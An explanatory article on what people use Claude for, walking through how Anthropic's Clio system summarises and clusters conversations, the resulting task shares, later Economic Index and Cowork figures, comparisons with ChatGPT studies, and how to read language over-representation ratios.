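# What people use Claude for, as measured by the Clio study

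## How Clio turns conversations into categories of use

In October 2024, people used Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, for software work more than for anything else. Building web and mobile applications alone made up over a tenth of conversations on Claude.ai. Tasks also varied by language. For example, Japanese and Chinese conversations dealt with elder care more often than conversations in general.

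Both findings come from Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", a system in which Claude models summarise users' conversations, group the summaries and name the groups, so that Anthropic's analysts can study the groups without reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system and its findings in *Clio*. Clio produces the categories along with the percentages instead of using categories fixed in advance, so what a figure like "over a tenth" means depends on how Clio draws them.

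### Why outsiders knew so little

Four months before Anthropic published Clio, little was publicly known about what people did with chatbots. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) found that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or released meaningful figures on patterns of use. The companies did have the data. Nicholas reviewed the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Copilot and Grok, and all five allowed monitoring of how people used the product.

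Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by scoring 14 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The average score had risen from 37 to 58 in half a year, but most developers still disclosed little about the impact of their released models, a category that includes usage reports.

Privacy is the obvious reason AI companies say little about how people use their chatbots. People ask for medical advice and for something like therapy, and employees paste in source code and confidential business data. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Competitors could learn from usage figures who a company's customers are, and the logs are worth money. Nicholas reports that researchers at Berkeley trained a capable chatbot for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. Logs can also embarrass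 a company if they reveal many unsavoury uses. A company that did want to study its logs would have trouble doing it by hand. Tamkin and colleagues put the traffic at millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and some would be distressing to read.

Researchers had to use conversations from other sources. From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave free access to the models behind ChatGPT to users who agreed to have their chats released. They collected about a million conversations, which they describe in *WildChat* (2024). LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about the same size, comes from a website where visitors compare models. In *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the research paper, Anthropic objects that such collections capture only specific contexts. That seems right, since somebody who seeks out a free GPT-4 page on Hugging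 Face, a site where developers share models, is probably not a typical chatbot user.

A few researchers had already studied a provider's own traffic on a smaller scale. Tamkin and colleagues cite one analysis of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and another of 10,000 with ChatGPT.

### The two samples

The task figures come from 1,000,000 conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, and the language figures come from 2,281,911 conversations from 24 October to 13 November. Both samples cover individuals on the Free and paid Pro plans of Claude.ai. They exclude business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses Claude through the API, which lets other companies' software, such as coding tools, call the model.

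The samples also weight conversations differently. For tasks, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, so a conversation with a single question counts as much as a long debugging session. For languages, they drew Claude's replies at random, and when several replies came from one conversation, they kept only the latest, with the transcript up to that point. A conversation with twenty replies was therefore close to twenty times as likely to be included as a conversation with one, as long as the draw took only a small part of all replies.

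Long conversations therefore weigh more in the language figures than in the task figures. If Spanish speakers mostly asked Claude short factual questions but occasionally wrote a long story with it, the stories would make up a larger share of the language sample than of the task sample, even though people's behavior was the same. So percentages from the two samples are not directly comparable. Neither sample counts people, so a user who opens ten conversations in a day has ten chances of being included.

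### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio first extracts *facets* from each conversation. A facet is one attribute, such as the number of turns, the language or the task. An ordinary program can count the turns. For facets that require reading the conversation, Clio gives the transcript and a question to Claude 3 Haiku, the cheaper of the two Claude models in the pipeline. For the task figures, the question was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Haiku had to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without proper nouns and without assuming good or bad faith on the user's part.

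That short answer matters because the later steps group and name the summaries without going back to the conversations. A chat that moved from a cover letter to a tax question to a recipe has to fit into two sentences. Because the summaries are in English, a Spanish request and a Japanese request for the same thing come out in similar words and can end up in the same group. If the analysts had asked a different question, such as one about the user's prompting style, which Tamkin and colleagues give as another example, the same conversations would have sorted into quite different groups.

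Next, a small language model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers act as coordinates, placing each summary at a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A summary about fixing a dishwasher lies near one about fixing a washing machine and far from one about writing a sonnet. The model, all-mpnet-base-v2, is a public one from outside Anthropic, so the announcement is not quite accurate when it credits every step to Claude. *CALLIOPE* (2026) presents an alternative to embeddings, in which a language model groups the texts by reasoning about them directly.

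An old algorithm called k-means then divides the points into *clusters*, groups of conversations whose summaries have similar embeddings. The analyst picks a number, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. Each point joins its nearest centre. Each centre then moves to the average position of the points that joined it, some points find that another centre is now nearer, and the two steps repeat until the arrangement settles. What the algorithm is trying to make small is the total

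$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - c_i \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$ and $c_i$ is the centre of the cluster it belongs to. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster.

K-means produces *k* clusters whether or not the data contain *k* natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe the kinds of conversation as a continuum rather than a set of well-separated groups, but found that k-means worked "surprisingly well" at identifying neighbourhoods within it. The border between a cluster about debugging scripts and one about explaining error messages therefore depends partly on the number of cluster centres and where the algorithm placed them.

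The number of clusters rises with the size of the sample and can run to many thousands. Anthropic withholds the exact numbers because anyone who knew them could work out how much coordinated abuse would be grouped into a larger cluster instead of forming its own.

To name each cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries picked at random from it and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries provide contrast. Without them, Sonnet might well call a cluster about adding fractions "help with maths homework", a name that would fit dozens of neighbouring clusters just as well. Clio also drops clusters with too few users and any whose description could identify somebody.

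### From clusters to top-level categories

Thousands of clusters are too many to read through, so Clio groups them into larger clusters, then groups those into still larger ones. The broadest groups are the *top-level categories*, such as web and mobile application development.

Most of the gathering falls to Sonnet, and it goes as follows:

1. Clio embeds the name and description of every cluster and uses k-means again, this time to split the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. The full list might not fit into a single prompt.
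2. Sonnet reads one neighbourhood at a time, with a few clusters from just over its border, and proposes broader headings.
3. Sonnet merges proposals from different neighbourhoods that amount to the same thing.
4. Sonnet assigns each cluster to the heading that fits it best. It has to pick one, even where several would do. Clio shuffles the order of the headings, so that none gains from standing first.
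5. Sonnet renames each heading after looking at what actually ended up under it.

The whole procedure repeats for each further level. To decide how many headings a level should have, Clio shrinks every level by the same factor:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$, $n_{\text{base}}$ the number at the bottom, $n_{\text{top}}$ the number at the top, and $L$ the number of levels, including the bottom and top. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top-level categories and three levels, the ratio of top to base is 1/100 and the exponent is 1/(3 − 1), or 1/2. The square root of 1/100 is 1/10, so each level has a tenth as many clusters as the one below it, and the middle level has 100. With four levels, the factor would be the cube root of 1/100, about 0.215, and the sequence would be 1,000, 215, 46, 10.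 These numbers are targets, and the prompts let Sonnet return anything from half the target to one and a half times it, so the middle level in the first example could have between 50 and 150 clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues use the three-level example to estimate what Clio costs to run. They put the total at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for Haiku to read them and a few dollars for all the naming and sorting.

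The number of top-level categories is a setting that affects the headline figures. With fewer categories, web development might be grouped with the rest of programming in a category far above a tenth of conversations, while with more, web and mobile development might be split into two categories, each well below a tenth. Clio's hierarchies usually have a few dozen top-level categories, and Tamkin and colleagues published the ten largest for Claude.ai. The order of those ten is meaningful only in relation to how finely Clio divided each kind of work.

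### One message, followed to the top

Tamkin and colleagues take their worked examples from WildChat, where the users had agreed to publication. In one of them somebody asks "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The person is fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing model further on new data, and the job is using too much of the graphics chip (the GPU) that does the computing. Clio handled the message like this:

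| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Summary | The user wants code or guidance to reduce GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model |
| Base cluster | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation |
| Middle level | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models |
| Top-level category | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |

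No single step is unreasonable. The summary cleans up the grammar and adds the idea that the user might want code. The base cluster drops the GPU, the middle level replaces language models with machine learning generally, and the top-level category drops computing. That category also contains an unrelated request to list things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

So a technical request can land outside every category with coding in its name, and adding up those categories to estimate the amount of coding would miss it. The estimate can also include requests that aren't about coding. Another WildChat user asked how to make a father character with a Minecraft add-on, and Clio put the request in a top-level category called "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". Counting that whole category as coding would include a good deal of design.

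Two examples from a published table are too few to show how often either thing happens. They also come from a run on WildChat, and Clio builds a new set of categories for each dataset. Software work was common enough on Claude.ai to fill large categories of its own, so Clio might have put the GPU question in a more fitting category there.

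## What people asked Claude to do

The ten largest of Clio's top-level categories held 61.2% of the million conversations from October 2024. Tamkin and colleagues give these shares:

| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile app development | 10.4% |
| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
| Education and career development | 7.1% |
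| AI and machine learning | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps and cloud infrastructure | 3.9% |
| Digital marketing and SEO | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualisation | 3.5% |

DevOps is the work of releasing software and keeping it running. SEO, or search engine optimisation, means writing web pages so they rank high in search results.

Almost two fifths of use falls outside the table. The remaining categories were each smaller than data analysis, the tenth largest, so there must be at least twelve of them.

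### How far coding led

Tamkin and colleagues say in their abstract that coding, writing and research are the most common uses. This fits the table better than the statement in their introduction that "coding and business use cases dominate".

Web and mobile development is the largest category, at only about one conversation in ten. Adding AI, DevOps and data analysis brings technical work to 23.8%. Some of the data analysis may have involved spreadsheets and no code, and the total without it is 20.3%. Writing is about as large if counted just as broadly, with content creation, academic writing and digital marketing adding up to 20.1%. Business strategy and digital marketing together make up 9.4%.

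Coding was probably the most common kind of use, but a share between a fifth and a quarter of conversations is too small to call dominant. The true share could be higher, because the unpublished categories may include more software work, and a technical request can end up in a category whose name doesn't mention computing, as the GPU question did.

The small clusters covered a wide range of other uses. People asked Claude to interpret dreams, analyse football matches, give hints for crosswords and help them prepare for disasters. Some had it run games of Dungeons & Dragons, describing the surroundings and keeping track of the rules, while others worked on models of traffic flow. Tamkin and colleagues also list a cluster about counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models were notorious for getting wrong. They give no sizes for these clusters, so we can infer very little about how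 common each use was.

### Claude beside other chatbots

People ask Claude to count the r's in "strawberry", presumably to test whether it can. This kind of testing was much more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where visitors compare models, than in Claude conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, they found many attempts to probe what the models could do and what they would refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

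WildChat, the collection from a free chatbot page, was also unusual because many of its users wanted prompts for Midjourney, which generates images from descriptions. These requests made up most of a category that Clio had named "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials". Someone who saw only that name would think of marketing work. The category names in the Claude.ai table could also mislead readers, especially "content creation and communication".

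Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in these collections, and Claude.ai's share fell within that range. This suggests that people did not use Claude for technical work unusually often in late 2024.

ChatGPT appears to be used differently. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline to sort a representative sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and computer programming only 4.2% of messages.

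United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the shares of the three big topics. Guidance made up about 29% of messages, including roughly 10% for tutoring. Information had grown from 14% to 24%, while writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. OpenAI also divided messages by what the user wanted, and found that 49% asked for information or advice and 40% asked the model to produce something, such as a draft, plan or program.

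These figures aren't directly comparable with Clio's. The ChatGPT study ran to July 2025, nine months after the Claude sample, and it counted messages, while Clio counted conversations. The categories also differ, so a request to explain a school subject could count as guidance on ChatGPT and as education on Claude. But the gap in programming is probably too wide for definitions to explain, because web and mobile development alone had more than twice the share on Claude.ai that all programming had on ChatGPT.

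One possible reason is that programmers had moved to other tools. Fortune (2025) noted that technical help, the ChatGPT category that includes programming, had the lowest apparent user satisfaction of the study's seven categories.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) objects that public datasets lean toward casual use, but one of them, WildChat, seems to lean the other way on programming. Its users were talking to OpenAI's models, yet coding's share of use was several times higher there than it later was on ChatGPT. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since WildChat is older and a larger share of chatbot users may have been technical then.

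### Why the next study put computing at 37%

In February 2025 Anthropic began the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude across the economy. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classified a million Claude.ai conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024 and placed 37.2% of them under computer and mathematical occupations. Clio's technical categories had made up between 20% and 24% of conversations on the same website and plans two months earlier.

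People's habits are unlikely to have changed that much in two months, but the two studies sorted conversations differently. Clio drew its categories from the conversations themselves, while Handa and colleagues started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 20,000 work tasks by occupation.

The researchers first had a Claude model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation: "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" They excluded conversations that got a "no". Claude then sorted the rest using a tree that Clio had built from the O*NET tasks, with 12 branches at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. At each level, Claude picked the option that fit best. The researchers matched the final task to an occupation, and the occupation to one of the broad groups in the results. Where O*NET lists a task under several occupations,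 they split the count equally among them.

Suppose a student asks Claude why a program written for a class keeps crashing. The conversation would probably pass the screen, because programmers do the same thing for a living. It would then be sorted under computing tasks, matched to one about debugging, and counted toward computer and mathematical occupations, even though the student has no occupation. Handa and colleagues point out that their figures describe tasks and don't show who was doing them.

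The screen raises the coding share by shrinking the total. They don't report how many conversations it removed, but it is easy to work out how many it would have to remove to explain the gap alone. If 23.8% of conversations are technical and all of them pass, the share reaches 37.2% when the total has shrunk to

$$\frac{0.238}{0.372} \approx 0.64$$

of its original size. The screen would have to remove 36% of all conversations without losing a single technical one. That is possible, but the word "possibly" in the question makes for a lenient screen. Even after it, 23% of the remaining conversations had nothing to do with work. Somebody planning their own diet counted toward dietitians, and somebody planning a holiday toward travel agents.

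In an appendix, Handa and colleagues repeated the analysis without the screen. They had Clio cluster 2.8 million conversations from late November to mid-December and matched whole clusters to O*NET tasks. The occupational groups' shares correlated with the original ones at 0.95 or higher. This makes it less likely that the screen largely determined the original shares, but it doesn't rule that out. Because one group is much larger than the others, the correlation would stay high even if that group lost several percentage points.

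The other difference is that a single O*NET group combines technical work that Clio split among many categories. It includes web development, AI, DevOps, much of the data analysis, and any technical work in Clio's unpublished categories. It also includes mathematics and help with computer networks.

Even within the December sample, the share of Claude use reported as coding could be any of four figures, depending on the category chosen. Nearly 50% of conversations fell under the top-level category for information technology, compared with the 37.2% under computer and mathematical occupations. One level down, software development and website maintenance had about 14%, and programming and debugging about 11%.

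When Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations, the occupational shares barely changed, so heavy users don't explain the high figure. The shares differed more between models. People used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for software work, and the older Claude 3 Opus more for creative and educational work. The release of a model that is good at coding can shift the figures by itself.

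### What changed in 2025

Because later reports kept the O*NET scheme, it is possible to follow the shares over time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, compared three samples of Claude.ai conversations:

| Occupational group | First report (December 2024) | February–March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 39.6% | 36.9% |
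| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 10.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Education and library | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.8% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Life, physical and social science | 6.3% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Business and financial operations | 5.9% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Architecture and engineering | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Management | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% |

Computing's share ended about where it began. Education's share grew by more than a third, and the shares of business, engineering and management tasks fell by two fifths or more. The number of business conversations may well have grown even though their share fell.

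Small changes in this table mean little. For August, Appel and colleagues give slightly lower figures in their text (36% for computing, 12.4% for education and 7.2% for science) than in their chart. The gap for computing is larger than the change in computing's share since December.

Code creation rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that more reliable models left people with fewer errors to fix.

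The figures for individual tasks are less consistent. O*NET contains two nearly identical tasks about modifying software to correct errors. One rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, and the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Likewise, "write new programs or modify existing programs" more than tripled, while "write, analyze, review, and rewrite programs" fell by more than half. These shifts could easily come from a model sorting conversations differently between near-identical tasks, and Anthropic did switch to a newer Claude model for the sorting between the second and third samples. But other data supports the general direction. In sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works directly on a programmer's files, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months.

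### Everyday use in 2026

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 covered more than 3,000 work tasks. The ten most common tasks, most of which involved coding, accounted for 24% of conversations. By February 2026 the top ten's share had fallen to 19%, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report: Learning curves* (2026). The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude also fell, from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic attributed this to an increase in everyday requests and to coding moving to the API.

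If that is right, the fall reflects a change in the use of Claude.ai more than in the use of Claude overall. A programmer who switches from pasting code into the chat window to using a coding tool drops out of the Claude.ai figures but may be using Claude more than before.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic added a classifier that labelled each conversation by its main output, choosing from more than 30 kinds. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

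The 37% and 17% figures for coding measure different things, so they don't show that coding's share fell. The 17% figure covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a newer product for office tasks, but not Claude Code. It also counts what Claude produced, so a programmer's question about why a function fails may count as an explanation rather than code. In the same report, computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage, though that figure may include Claude Code.

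The June report also shows that use varies with the time of day, week and year. About 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Clio's table is based on eight consecutive days in October, and the first Economic Index figures on the week before Christmas. The broad categories would probably be similar in a different week, but a seasonal topic could look much more or less common than it is over a year.

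People still seem to use ChatGPT more for personal purposes than Claude. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use outside work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. But Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use, and a split into work and non-work has no separate category for it, so the real difference is smaller than the gap between the raw percentages.

### Cowork and a shift in the labels

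Office work, whose share of Claude.ai use fell in 2025, is the main use of Cowork. Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 to let people without programming skills give Claude longer tasks, such as building a slide deck or reconciling spreadsheets. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) used an automated system to sort 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May into 20 fixed categories. Business processes and operations was the largest category, with 33.4% of sessions, followed by content creation and copywriting with 16.4%. Software development accounted for 8.7%, DevOps and infrastructure for 7%, and research for 6.4%.

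Business operations came out so large partly because the list of categories has no separate entries for marketing, finance or human resources, so much of that work went into the business category. The sampling may have lowered the category's share, because Anthropic collected at most a fixed number of sessions per hour. That limit gives busy hours too little weight, and office work presumably fills the busy hours. The low figure for software is less surprising, since programmers have Claude Code.

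Anthropic chose those three weeks because the category shares had shifted around 11 May. The pattern suggested a change in its labelling system rather than in what users were doing, so the analysis uses only sessions from after the change. Comparing April with late May would have shown a trend in Cowork use that probably wasn't real.

Anthropic measured a similar effect in the Economic Index, where Appel and colleagues also track how often people hand Claude a whole task instead of working through it together. When two Claude models labelled the same August 2025 conversations, the share of this automated use was 45% with the older model and 49% with the newer one. The four-point difference came from the change of model, not from a change in how people used Claude.

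### Which figures can be compared

The occupational shares from December 2024 to August 2025 are the closest to a consistent time series. They cover the same product and use the same list of tasks, so the growth in education, more than three points across three samples, is probably real. The combined share of the ten largest tasks fell from 24% to 19%. This comparison is also fair because it uses the same task list, but it applies only to Claude.ai, not to all use of Claude.

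Clio's October 2024 table can't be extended with the newer, similar categories that Appel and colleagues released with their data. Clio creates new categories for each dataset, so "web and mobile app development" in one run may not cover the same kinds of conversations in another. For the same reason, the comparison with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M works for coding as a whole and for obvious oddities such as the Midjourney prompts, but not category by category.

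Comparisons within the June 2026 outputs or within the Cowork categories are sound, such as weekdays against weekends. But neither set is comparable with other data, so neither can be used to tell whether coding has risen or fallen since 2024.

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index page still listed its last update as 26 June. A narrower study appeared on 5 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of research use in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code. In Clio's table, data analysis made up only 3.5% of all Claude.ai use, including use unrelated to research.

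## How use differed between languages

Clio's table of tasks pools every language people used with Claude. To see how languages differed, Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters in which one language turned up much more often than in the sample as a whole. They published examples for Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The ratio below is a language's share of the cluster divided by its share of all conversations in the sample:

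| Language | Cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Anime and manga | 6.6 |
| Chinese | Crime, thriller and mystery fiction | 4.4 |
| Japanese | Economic trends and investment | 3.9 |
| Spanish | Economic theories | 3.5 |
| Japanese | Elder care | 3.3 |

Child health and environmental conservation also stood out in Spanish, and elder care in Chinese.

Elder care and economics each appear for two languages. The Spanish economics cluster is about explaining theories, which sounds like coursework, while the Japanese one sounds more like finance. Clio titled the elder care cluster "Research and develop solutions for aging populations and elderly care", which fits a policy paper or a business plan better than a question about caring for a relative.

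### What the ratio measures

The over-representation ratio is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{language} \mid \text{cluster})}{P(\text{language})}$$

where the top is the language's share of the cluster and the bottom is its base rate, meaning its share of the whole sample. The share of a cluster that is in a language equals the share of all conversations that are in both, divided by the cluster's size. Substituting that in gives

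$$r = \frac{P(\text{language and cluster})}{P(\text{cluster})\,P(\text{language})} = \frac{P(\text{cluster} \mid \text{language})}{P(\text{cluster})}$$

A ratio of 3.3 means both that Japanese is 3.3 times as common in elder-care conversations as in all conversations, and that elder care is 3.3 times as common in Japanese conversations as in all conversations.

Every figure in this example except the ratio of 3.3 is invented. If 4% of a million conversations were in Japanese and 0.1% were about elder care, there would be 40,000 Japanese conversations and 1,000 about elder care. With a ratio of 3.3, Japanese would make up 13.2% of the elder-care cluster, or 132 conversations, which is 0.33% of Japanese use. If web development were 10% of all use and had a Japanese ratio of 0.8, it would still account for 3,200 Japanese conversations, about 24 times as many as elder care.

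A topic can therefore have a high ratio and still be uncommon. Constellation Research's *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases* gets this wrong when it says Japanese usage "revolves around" anime and manga, economics and elderly care, because coding or translation could be far more common in Japanese than all three together.

Another common misreading concerns the comparison group. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the Chinese crime-fiction figure as "4.4x the base rate for other languages", but the comparison is with the whole sample, Chinese included. The paper's own wording invites the mistake, because Tamkin and colleagues introduce the examples as topics more prevalent in non-English conversations than in English ones, which is a different comparison from the one their ratios make. With *p* for the base rate, the ratio against all other languages would be

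$$r_{\text{others}} = \frac{r(1-p)}{1-pr}$$

For a rare language, the ratio against all languages is close to the ratio against all other languages. In the invented example, the first is 3.3 and the second is about 3.65. For a common language, the two can differ greatly. If English made up 60% of the sample (also an invented figure), a topic with an English ratio of 1.5 would be six times as common in English as in the other languages.

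The ratio *r* can't exceed 1/*p*, because a language can't make up more than 100% of a cluster. If English had a base rate of 60%, its ratio couldn't exceed 1.67, even in a cluster entirely in English. For this reason alone, a list of the highest ratios will favour less common languages. Japanese had a ratio of 6.6, so it can't have made up more than about 15% (1/6.6) of the real sample.

### Culture and other explanations

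Anthropic's announcement of Clio describes the differences as "reflecting varying cultural contexts and needs". This is easy to believe for anime and manga, which come from Japan and have a large ratio, 6.6. Elder care is less straightforward. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, but China has a smaller share of people over 65 than the United States or most of Europe, so age structure alone doesn't explain why the topic stood out in Chinese.

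The people who use Claude in a given language aren't a random sample of its speakers, and this can produce high ratios even without cultural differences. Suppose only students ask about economic theory. If students wrote 10% of all conversations but 35% of the Spanish ones, the ratio for Spanish would be 3.5, even if Spanish-speaking students asked about it no more often than other students.

Programmers may also tend to write to Claude in English whatever their first language. That would lower coding's share of conversations in other languages and raise the share of every other topic. But this effect is too small to explain the published ratios. Clio's technical categories made up 23.8% of conversations in October 2024. If a language had none of that use and was otherwise typical, the share of each other topic would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.238), or about 1.3, so a ratio of 3.5 must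 have a more specific cause.

Languages also don't correspond to countries. People write Spanish in Spain, across most of Latin America and in the United States. Anthropic did not offer Claude in mainland China in late 2024, so the Chinese conversations must have come from places such as Taiwan and Singapore, from Chinese speakers elsewhere, and from people who got around the restriction. Readers in Beijing may not share these users' interest in crime fiction. Tamkin and colleagues couldn't separate these groups because Clio did not support analysis by geography.

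One person may also use different languages for different topics. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) examines people who switch between Papiamentu (a Caribbean creole), Dutch, English and Spanish. Each participant group chatted with a model about university and about culture. English dominated both conversations, but participants used more Papiamentu for culture, especially with a GPT model, and more English and Dutch for university. This matched their habits elsewhere, as 59.5% reported preferring Dutch at university and 83.3% reported preferring Papiamentu with friends. If bilingual Claude users behave similarly, a high ratio may partly reflect which language people choose for a topic rather than which community cares about it.

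The language labels are also imprecise. Claude 3 Haiku named the "main languages" of each conversation and could name more than one, so a conversation in which an English speaker practised Japanese could count toward both languages. This may affect another finding. Tamkin and colleagues mention, only in their conclusion, that people used Claude for language learning more in non-English languages.

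### How solid the individual ratios are

The published examples come from thousands of clusters and have no error margins. When an analyst picks the highest ratios from so many clusters, some will be high by chance. Suppose a cluster has 50 conversations and a language has a base rate of 4%. On average, two of the 50 would be in that language, but about one such cluster in 280 would have seven or more by chance alone, which is a ratio of at least 3.5. Among 3,000 clusters of that size, about ten would have a ratio that high.

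Chance matters much less in larger clusters. For the elder-care example with 1,000 conversations, a 95% interval around 3.3 runs from about 2.8 to 3.8. The full sample had almost 2.3 million conversations, so most clusters probably held at least about a hundred, and chance is unlikely to explain much of a ratio like 6.6. But this calculation treats every conversation as independent, and the true uncertainty would be larger if, for example, a class worked on the same assignment or one novelist opened a new chat for each chapter.

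Overlap between clusters is harder to quantify. Tamkin and colleagues warn in a footnote that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, and that clusters similar to the published ones may have a different mix of languages. Suppose Clio had put another 1,000 elder-care conversations into a second cluster, about choosing a nursing home, and only 2% of them were in Japanese. Together the two clusters would be 7.6% Japanese, and the overall ratio for elder care would be 1.9 instead of 3.3.

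The language sample also gives more weight to long conversations, which could affect the results for fiction. If crime stories are equally long in every language, this makes the cluster bigger but does not change the ratio. It raises the ratio only if the difference in length between Chinese and other crime stories is proportionally larger than the difference between Chinese and other conversations in general. For example, if Chinese crime stories had twice as many replies as crime stories overall, and Chinese conversations were otherwise average in length, the sampling would turn a ratio of 2.2 into 4.4. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened.

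Errors in sorting are a weaker explanation, since Clio was about equally accurate in all the languages Anthropic tested.

### What the country figures add

In September 2025 Anthropic published figures on Claude.ai use in more than 150 countries and every US state. Appel and colleagues measured use per head with an index of the same form as Clio's language ratio: a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. The United States had the most use in total, at 21.6%, followed by India at 7.2% and Brazil at 3.7%. Adjusting for population changes the order completely:

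| Country | Use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| New Zealand | 4.05 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Use of Claude per head rises strongly with a country's income, and the mix of tasks changes with use per head. Coding made up over half of use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide, and Appel and colleagues found the same tilt toward coding in other countries with low use per head. Countries with higher use per head had a wider spread of tasks, with more education, science and business.

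This pattern closely resembles the adoption effect. Where Claude is still rare, programmers make up a large share of its users, and other people bring other tasks as they join. But the data compare different countries at one moment, so they don't show this change happening within any single country. India's large software industry alone could produce the same result.

Use also varied within the US, even though language varies much less between states than between countries. IT use was more common in California, financial services in Florida, and document editing and career help in Washington, DC. Local industries seem to be enough to create such differences.

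The country figures don't directly test Clio's language ratios. They group use by country rather than language, and they date from August 2025, when more people were using Claude for a wider range of tasks.

### ChatGPT in four countries

The closest later evidence on topics comes from a study of ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people paid to share their full chat histories. The researchers clustered each country's conversations separately, using a method much like Clio's, and found 36 to 53 topics per country.

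Unlike Clio's ratios, their results show how large the distinctive topics were. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Health and wellness was the largest in Brazil (9.2%) and India (8.0%), and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria (7.0%). Self-reflection and emotions made up 5.5% of conversations in Brazil and weren't among the top 15 topics anywhere else. Religion was a separate theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

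When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the same conversations into OpenAI's fixed list of 24 topics, most of the differences between languages disappeared. The overall split was close to the worldwide one, with practical guidance at 28.8%. Questions about symptoms and questions about prayer can both count as guidance there. Claude's use may also look much more alike across languages in broad categories than in the narrow clusters Anthropic chose to publish.

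Some of the national differences come from who took part. Advice on earning money online was among the top five topics in India and Pakistan, but the researchers had recruited everyone through Clickworker, a site where people do small paid tasks online. The median age also ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and younger participants asked more about education and programming. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared men with women, they resampled whole users instead of single conversations so that a few heavy users couldn't create a difference. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, and no gender gap in OpenAI's topics remained.

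Programming made up only 7.6% of the donated Indian ChatGPT conversations, but more than half of Indian use of Claude. The samples and definitions differ, and the ChatGPT histories go back to December 2022, but the gap is so wide that the choice of chatbot probably matters more than anything about India. A similar gap could exist between Japanese speakers who use Claude and those who use ChatGPT.

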